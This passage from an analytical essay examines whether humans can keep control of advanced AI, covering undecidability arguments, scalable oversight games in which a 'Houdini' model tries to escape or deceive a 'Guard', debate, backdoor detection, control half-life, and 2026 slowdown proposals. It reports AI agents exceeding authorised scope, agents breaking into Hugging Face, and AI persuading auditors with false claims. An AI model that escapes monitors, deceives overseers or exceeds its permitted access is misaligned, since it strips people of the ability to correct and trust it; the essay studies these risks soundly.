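The harm test would therefore reveal whether T stops. Since this works for every program, the company would have solved the halting problem. Turing showed that nobody can, so the perfect harm test can't exist.

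The proof is sound, but it rules out much less than the title suggests. A company needs only one agent that it can trust, not a correct verdict on every possible agent, and it can refuse to run any program it cannot verify. This policy would reject many harmless programs, but it is compatible with the proof. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), an earlier application of the halting problem to machines that might do harm, notes that an algorithm may still give correct answers for some inputs.

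The proof doesn't involve intelligence either. Under Rice's theorem, a related result, no general test can decide any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) derives the theorem from the halting problem by the same method of running one program before another. No test can therefore decide whether an arbitrary payroll program ever miscalculates a salary, yet companies manage to run payroll software. The theorem can't explain why superintelligence would be harder to control than ordinary software.

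In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no method can verify an arbitrary AI, but they show that engineers can build provably aligned systems from parts and operations already proved safe. One of their designs puts a judge program between the AI and the world, which replaces any output it rejects with a harmless default. The AI must also finish within a fixed number of steps, because otherwise it might never produce an output to judge.

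The bank's limits on the invoice agent work in much the same way. A program that refuses any payment above $5,000 is short enough to verify, and it works however clever or inscrutable the agent is. But it only enforces the rule as written, and "never harm the company" is harder to put into code than a payment limit. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. Engineers couldn't try every case either, since an input of just 300 bits, enough for about 38 letters, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

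Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply that people could use only verifiable programs. They note that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software behaves as intended, works for tasks such as train scheduling. They think a superintelligence that could help with epidemics or poverty could not be verified this way, because it would need a general programming language and the state of the whole world as its input. This objection is more serious than the theorem, but it is an engineering judgement that the theorem does not establish. A simple program could limit what even a very general system sends out. People would then have to decide whether to use the system's output, such as a vaccine design.

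One of their own illustrations shows that a problem with no general solution can have solvable cases. Busy beavers are simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping, and no general method can identify them. In 2016, about 40 machines with five states remained unresolved. In 2024, an online group of mathematicians and programmers settled all of them with a computer-checked proof. This is encouraging for particular cases, but the question had been open for decades, and a five-state machine is far simpler than any useful AI.

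A safe design also protects people only if they use it. Yampolskiy reproduces an argument that somebody could copy a provably safe AI, strip out its safety features and release the altered version. The original could remain under control even if the altered copy did not, so controlling one system is easier than controlling every system anyone might build.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" confuses this debate. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they separate capability, what an AI system can do, from power, the ability to change one's environment. People today have almost the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but their technology gives them enough power to alter the climate.

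On this view, AI escapes control by gaining power as its capabilities grow and then using that power against people's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor say that those who fear superintelligence have mostly given up on keeping AI from gaining power, so they try to align powerful AI with people's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI from gaining the power, though they accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. For example, an invoice agent without bank credentials can't pay anyone, however capable it is.

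The distinction between capability and power is useful because people can decide what an AI system has access to. But a capable system can also gain power without authorisation by finding a security hole or talking somebody into granting access. Owners may also hand over power willingly because it is profitable, as in scenarios of gradual disempowerment. In 2026, AI agents from leading companies exceeded their authorised scope, so developers could not always enforce limits even on systems well short of superintelligence.

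Narayanan and Kapoor think people using AI can match AI alone, while Yampolskiy predicts the opposite. As AI improves and the brain stays the same, he expects the human part to become "nothing but a bottleneck" that somebody eventually removes. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, adding a person made the results worse where AI was already better than people, which is closer to Yampolskiy's prediction. Better ways of dividing the work might change that. But people who need an AI system's help to understand its plans also depend on its honesty, and comparing their abilities can't show whether it is honest.

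### Bounded services and clever staff

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a way to get superhuman abilities without a superhuman agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he described a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task, resources and time. If people were planning a factory, one service might propose designs, others might check the cost and fire risk, and people would choose. None of the services would run the project or pursue goals of its own after its task ended. Drexler thought even AI research could work this way.

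In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) calls superhuman, general-purpose AI with its own goals and agency "inherently uncontrollable". The danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that plays Go far better than any person is not dangerous in this way, because it can do nothing else.

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same work, he says that systems lacking at least one of the three are probably manageable in principle. He also favours composite systems whose parts people can monitor. For a system that acts by itself, he wants a guarantee, which he defines as a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. Ideally, engineers would prove mathematically that a feature such as an off switch works. They can now write such proofs for short programs and simple properties, and he hopes AI will help them prove more.

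Drexler and Aguirre therefore largely agree that people could control bounded AI. It is less clear that companies will stop at bounded AI. Aguirre expects competition to push them towards full autonomy, so he wants governments to cap the computing power used for AI. Since 2019 the industry has moved towards general agents that work for long periods, which counts against Drexler's services model as a forecast. But many of these agents still run as separate copies, each in its own sandbox with one task to finish, so his design has not disappeared.

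Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is more confident. He expects people to remain in charge of AI systems smarter than they are, much as a leader can direct a staff of brilliant people. He argues that humans' desire to dominate comes from evolution rather than intelligence, and that engineers have no reason to build it into AI. In the design he favours, the AI predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses the one with the lowest penalty. Engineers would permanently fix some of the penalties as guardrails, such as a very high one for a household robot that swings a knife near a person.

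This would remove one reason for AI to seek power, but it would leave Wiener's problem unsolved. Engineers would still have to write objectives that capture what people want, and a guardrail could prevent only the harm that the AI foresees. LeCun also believes that large language models cannot reach human-level intelligence and lack guardrails of this kind. His confidence therefore applies mainly to a design that few people use yet, and little to the agents companies sell now.

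If he is wrong about motives, experience with other dangerous machines may be a poor guide. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that the damage from a plane crash or a reactor meltdown does not try to spread or to avoid being cleaned up. An AI agent that sought power would work against the people trying to stop it, so safety measures good enough for accidents might fail against it.

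### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that AI has little room to surpass people in many areas, because human performance is already close to the limit set by randomness in the events involved. They made two predictions that could test this. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

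A small calculation shows why forecasting might have such a limit. The Brier score measures a forecast by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event really has a 70 percent chance of happening, a perfect forecaster says 70 percent and averages:

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

Somebody who says 60 percent averages 0.22. Even a perfect AI would look only slightly better than this person.

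The forecasting website Metaculus runs seasonal cups in which anyone can predict the answers to dozens of questions about current events. In the summer of 2025 an AI system from the British company Mantic finished eighth, and an AI has since won one of the cups. The cups only partly match the terms of the prediction. Many of the questions concern politics and international affairs, though others are about economics, technology or sport. The entrants include some very good forecasters, but they mostly compete as individuals, and Narayanan and Kapoor were most confident about teams.

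Luck also plays a part in any single win. If an AI and 19 people were equally good and nobody else had a chance, the AI would win one cup in twenty on average. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is also open to some interpretation, because they were unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration (stating probabilities that don't match how often things happen). The win is good evidence that AI has caught up with strong individual forecasters. To refute the prediction, AI would have to beat trained teams repeatedly on geopolitical questions, by a margin large enough to matter.

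The evidence on persuasion is much more detailed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people in nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader, then rated it again. The table shows the average change in points compared with a chat about something unrelated.

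| Human persuaders | Change they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did an average of eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written in their place. No individual persuader in the first two experiments reached the AI's average.

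The AI's lead seems to have come from speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up.

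In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. But when the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on a new decision about donating was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

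The study closely matches the phrase "trained humans", although the persuaders worked alone. It doesn't match "against their own self-interest", because changing their opinion on a policy doesn't harm people, and they gladly give part of £1 to children in need. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a similar test, in which people could give up a £20 bonus, for this reason. Their exact prediction therefore remains untested, and an ethical test would be hard to design because the persuaders would have to try to talk people into real harm.

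Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for the prediction has held up less well, because people do not seem to be near the limit of persuasion, at least in text conversations with strangers. The two also wrote that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas, but here it made the difference between people losing and drawing level.

The self-interest condition also matters less for oversight than it might seem, because an overseer can approve a bad plan without knowingly acting against her own interests. She only has to believe a false claim about the plan. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI with the wrong goals could influence the people who audit it. Their results suggest making the AI present its case briefly and slowly, which resembles Bainbridge's advice that computers should make decisions at a speed people can follow.

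### Can weaker AI oversee stronger AI?

Scalable oversight is based on the idea that people who can't judge an AI's work alone might do better with help from other AI systems. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker AI judges. A judge who can't find a mistake in one system's argument may recognise it when the other, equally capable system points it out. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about a story they couldn't read. They were right 60 percent of the time without help and 88 percent of the time after reading a debate between AI systems that had read the story.

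In nested oversight, a trusted AI supervises a slightly more capable one. Once people trust the second system, it supervises a third, and so on. The method fails if any step fails. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, three steps in a row succeed only 73 percent of the time.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well this would work. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini" that wants to escape or deceive it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the Guard's chance of winning is:

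p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

E_H and E_G are the two players' ratings in that game. A Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9 percent of games. Engels and colleagues then compared each model's rating in the games with its general ability, as measured by a public ranking based on people's votes between chatbot answers. They used this comparison to estimate how a Guard with the best number of nested steps would do against a Houdini 400 points above it in general ability.

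| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify a hidden killer through discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor must spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate would be right half the time by tossing a coin, so its much higher figure is less impressive than it looks. In all four games, the chance of success generally fell further as the gap grew.

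The trends within the games are more encouraging. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Mafia, extra ability helped the villagers more than the killer. In Backdoor Code, it helped attackers more than auditors, but the stronger attackers were mainly better at writing backdoors that worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker attackers. Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should look for forms of oversight that favour the overseer from the start and in which extra ability helps the overseer most.

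The percentages do not predict what would happen with superintelligence. The researchers told the models to deceive, the backdoors were often obvious to humans, and describing an escape in a story is much easier than carrying one out. The games also left out most of the protections a company could add, such as sandboxes and limits on access. But a real superintelligence might be much more than 400 points ahead.

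One weakness of debate is that a dishonest debater can split a false argument into so many steps that its opponent knows there is a mistake somewhere but can't find it. In June 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a version of debate in which one AI breaks the argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. They proved that this can defeat the tactic without requiring the honest side to have vastly more computing power. The proof assumes that the conclusion does not depend on tiny differences in those estimates, and it is not yet known how many real arguments meet that condition.

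AI checkers can already outperform people at some kinds of oversight, as Anthropic's automatic check did with the planted dangerous commands. But if an agent issued ten such commands and the check had an independent 89 percent chance of blocking each one, it would block all ten only 31 percent of the time.

Engels and colleagues describe this build-up of risk with a control half-life, the time after which the chance of still being in control has fallen to one half:

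t½ = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

Here p is the chance of permanently losing control each time oversight faces a critical test, and τ is the time between tests. With one test a month, the half-life is 69 months if p is 1 percent and less than seven months if p is 10 percent. People can lengthen the half-life by improving oversight, which lowers p, or by facing critical tests less often, which raises τ.

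## If control cannot last, what does slowing AI down achieve?

If every critical test carries the same risk, people will lose control eventually, and a longer half-life only postpones the loss. In that case, oversight is mainly a way to delay superintelligence.

Several people hold parts of this view, though few state it as strongly. Yampolskiy expects somebody to remove the human bottleneck eventually, and lennxa expects people to lose control. Sam Altman came close to the same view in a post on 30 November 2026, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026): "AI systems vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued this at more length that day in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They think people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system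 if it became too much smarter than them.

Altman still thinks delay can achieve something lasting. He wants limits on superintelligence that rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, argues that nobody should build AI that could threaten human survival until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely. If nothing could change in the meantime, delay would only give people more years in charge before they lost control.

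### Three ways to slow AI down

If a hospital required a doctor to approve every diagnosis an AI system suggests, patients would wait longer for their results, but the system's developer would finish its next model just as soon. This kind of oversight slows the use of finished AI, as does having a clerk approve invoices or a remote agent advise a robotaxi.

Oversight can also slow AI research. At an AI company, people choose which experiments to run, check the code that agents write and decide which results to build on. If they take longer, the next model arrives later, and the models it helps to develop may arrive later too.

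A company or government can also deliberately pause some or all work on new models, for a set time or until developers meet a condition. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman mentions this option, along with avoiding possibly dangerous kinds of training, such as rewarding models for success at long tasks. He considers these proposals flawed, as he does his own proposal, the leash.

Only slower research and deliberate pauses delay superintelligence directly. Slower use can delay it indirectly, because customers' payments fund part of developers' research. But a hospital that checks every AI diagnosis may still buy as many as before. Someone who values oversight as a way to gain time should therefore care more about what happens inside a few AI companies than about rules for hospitals and banks.

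### How much people still limit AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. If the 26 percent refers to working time and Claude's part took no time, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74 percent would still take as long as before. If Claude led 90 percent, research could go ten times as fast. The need for human work can therefore greatly limit the speed of research for a long time, then stop limiting it fairly suddenly.

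This calculation is only a rough guide, because Claude also speeds up the work that people lead, and people may need longer to supervise the work that Claude leads.

OpenAI reported the same month that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. This figure leaves out failed tasks. If the agents succeeded at 80 percent of all tasks, for example, they completed fewer than 40 percent of them without help.

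Both companies produced these figures themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A high figure might impress investors and a low one might reassure regulators, so it is hard to say whether the companies would be tempted to overstate or understate the figures.

Independent evidence is scarce. In the AI as Normal Technology keynote, Narayanan described an experiment in which agents receive a few thousand dollars and a research problem whose solution has been found but not yet published, so the agents can't look up the answer and the original researchers can judge their work. Kirgis and colleagues reported two such cases in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but they suggest that people were still contributing judgment the agents lacked.

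AI companies worry about a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better successor. Narayanan points out that the term covers very different things. At one extreme, a language model suggests many small changes and a program keeps those that work, as in Karpathy's autoresearch. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers. He expects AI to improve its own speed and efficiency first, because those are easy to measure.

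OpenAI's account of its own progress suggests that the loop is still fairly weak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company attributes its models' much faster improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term research and spending on computing, and only partly to automation. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warns that AI could produce a rapid series of fundamental advances as soon as 2027. He bases this on mathematics, where OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for over a year when an upgraded model began to answer one long-standing question after another. AI research may not follow the same pattern, since testing an idea for a new model can take weeks of computing.

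### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Axios reported in August. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit.

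OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a release keeps the model from customers, but it delays later models only if the company also stops using the model for research.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a broader slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

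Amodei wanted independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, but did not want to halt training.

The leaders of rival companies, including Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, supported him, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The two governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller step than agreeing to slow down.

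In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" but proposed a law to slow development of the most advanced AI. The law would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as a first step, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

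The six-week delay in that title applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic moved pretraining from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and was not reacting to a particular incident (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

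### OpenAI's proposed speed limit

Eight days before Amodei's second essay, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits they would not cross until they had better ways to monitor AI. "I'd like an industry standard that specifies a first limit on development," he wrote, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Developers could go beyond that limit only after reaching a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

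He suggested basing the limits partly on log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

log-perplexity = the average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, so a lower score is better. OpenAI measures the score on company code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, the score a model would get if it always gave the right piece a probability of 37 percent. The model that began solving long-standing mathematical problems scored about 0.76, which corresponds to always giving it 47 percent. At 50 percent, the score would be 0.69. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

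A limit of this kind could miss a lot of progress. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Most of the improvement between them came from later stages of training, including training models to reason step by step. A limit just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of that progress. Scores are also hard to compare between companies that divide text into different pieces, and outsiders can't check results on OpenAI's private code.

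Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI would leave the limits to an agreement between companies, while Amodei wants a law that would let the authorities block dangerous training. It also notes that OpenAI did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. These omissions matter because a company that slows down can't tell on its own whether its rivals have done the same.

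### What a year is worth

Suppose the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need, doubles every four months, in line with recent estimates. A full one-year pause would then prevent three doublings that year, or an eightfold increase. If AI could complete 16-hour tasks at the start of the year, without the pause it could complete tasks of 128 hours, or more than three working weeks, by the end.

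In general, a full pause of m months forgoes growth by a factor of:

2^(m / d)

where d is the doubling time in months. The same pause is worth much more when progress is fast:

| Doubling time | Six-week pause | One-year pause | Two-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.15 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 4 months | 1.27 | 8 | 64 |
| 2 months | 1.6 | 64 | 4,096 |

These factors measure task length, and AI that can do tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as useful or dangerous. The calculation assumes that all progress stops during the pause and resumes at the old speed afterwards.

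Slowing research gains less time than pausing it for the same length of time. If human checking halved the speed of progress for a year, AI would improve by one and a half doublings instead of three. It would end the year where it would otherwise have been after six months, so later models would arrive six months late.

According to Lifland's modelling, the measures companies have taken or proposed would delay AI even less. He estimated how much later AI would become able to fully automate AI research, and then nearly all white-collar work, if developers had to wait before using each improved model for research.

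| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Lifland describes the delays for the longer period as medians of a very wide range of possible results. For that period, he also generously assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. The delay is longer by the second milestone, presumably because more models have had to wait by then.

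He estimated that a six-week pretraining delay, like Anthropic's, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Research continues during those weeks, so training starts later but with better methods, which he estimates would recover about 94 percent of the lost time.

A waiting period has a clear advantage over most human oversight because it slows research directly without holding back the new model's other uses. The developer can't use the model to build the next one during that time, but customers could still use it. A hospital that checks every diagnosis slows its own use of AI without directly slowing research.

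### What people could do with the time

The most important use of the time would be safety research that makes control last longer. Suppose people have a 10 percent chance of losing control at each critical test. If that risk never falls, they have only a 12 percent chance of still being in control after 20 tests, and spacing the tests further apart would only postpone the loss. But if safety research halves the risk after every test, to 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, they have about an 81 percent chance of never losing control.

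Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models could not yet act or deceive well enough to teach researchers much. He compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, so researchers can now test ways to prevent it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his other priorities for the extra time, including better testing and better interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models).

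Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, rather than one or two, even if AI helps with the safety research. Pachocki expects AI to speed up safety research less than it could speed up pretraining, and he expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse. More capable models are better at recognising when somebody is testing them. If a team needs six months to study a model and the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, the newest models will handle tasks 2.8 times as long by the time the team finishes.

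Governments could also use the time to catch up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The 16-month delay to the EU AI Act's rules for uses such as recruitment, for example, is long enough for four doublings, a factor of 16. A slowdown in AI would help only if governments did not also take longer to act.

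An extra year helps workers more if AI is changing their jobs quickly. It gives them 25 percent more time to adapt if the change takes four years, but only 5 percent more if it takes 20. A clerk could learn to audit AI agents in a year, but a year is far too short to replace the decade of experience that a senior lawyer brings to checking a contract.

### What delay costs

Delay also postpones whatever good AI would have done. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Narayanan notes in the AI as Normal Technology keynote that clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years, which makes Amodei's forecast look optimistic. Even with slow trials, a drug found a year later may reach patients a year later, unless it would have spent that year waiting for a trial anyway.

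A rough calculation shows why many people would accept a delay. Suppose AI has an 80 percent chance of bringing 100 good years and otherwise brings none. A one-year delay reduces the 100 years to 99, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than about 0.8 percentage points. The calculation is very different for someone with a fatal illness, because a cure that arrives a year late may be useless to them. If the delay did not improve the chance of success, the extra year of human control would have to justify it alone.

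A pause by one company may also delay superintelligence by much less time than the pause lasts. Suppose the leading developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for a year. If the rival carries on, it catches up after three months, so the pause gains three months at most. If the rival is less careful, the pause might make the outcome worse. The pause could slow rivals a little, because a company at the front accelerates the rest of the field, as Amodei concedes.

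Countries face the same problem. Amodei argues that the United States must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and he wants to preserve the American lead with chip export controls. Lifland replies that this lead over China is far shorter than the many years of slowdown he considers necessary. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without letting the United States fall behind.

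Anthropic's strategy is to stay near the front while encouraging rivals to copy its safety practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that the strategy also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence. He agrees with Amodei that the United States has room for reasonable precautions, but he says Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small.

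Amodei and Altman also have a commercial interest in how any slowdown works. Amodei says a coordinated slowdown would let the leading developers do safety work without losing their commercial advantage. This interest is a good reason to have outsiders set the limits and check compliance, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong, and both their companies have already accepted some costs.

Progress can also build up during a pause. Suppose a developer trains no new models for a year, but its researchers keep finding better methods and its suppliers keep delivering chips. If better methods and more chips would have provided two of the year's three expected doublings in AI ability, the developer can recover those two soon after training resumes. The year's pause then delays progress by only about four months, and AI's abilities may jump fourfold in a short time, giving researchers and governments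 less chance to react than steady progress would have. A pause that also covered research and chips would avoid much of this, but it would be harder to enforce.

### If adoption takes decades anyway

Narayanan doubts that oversight is the main thing slowing AI down. He says better models first have to become useful products, then early users have to learn to work with them, and finally whole organisations have to change. He expects the last stage to take decades. Companies have to make agents reliable, connect them to existing systems, and give them knowledge that experienced staff have never written down. Governments have to change rules that forbid some useful applications.

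He argues that these obstacles would shrink gradually even if models stopped improving, because existing models already have much of AI's economic potential. If he is right, a one-year pause in research would cost the economy little, since companies would still have plenty to do with the models they have. It would also give workers little extra time, because companies would keep reorganising their jobs. If new models could quickly take over most white-collar work, as Lifland expects, a pause would cost the economy much more and give workers much more time.

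Narayanan also denies that recursive self-improvement leads automatically to superintelligence. He points to the limits he sees on forecasting and to advances that require slow experiments in the physical world. He thinks a future in which AI owns and runs companies would harm human dignity and democracy even if the AI were aligned, so he wants policy to prevent it. He concedes that people might be unable to stay in control in "some distant future", but thinks it is far too early to give up.

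Narayanan's argument is strongest for banks, hospitals and other organisations that must reorganise to make full use of AI. It applies much less well to AI companies, whose staff build the tools and can adopt a new model as soon as it works. Even if Anthropic's ratings of Claude's work are generous, the rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent took six months rather than decades. Narayanan also makes an exception for sudden changes such as recursive self-improvement. Slow adoption could therefore protect many jobs for years but do little to delay superintelligence.
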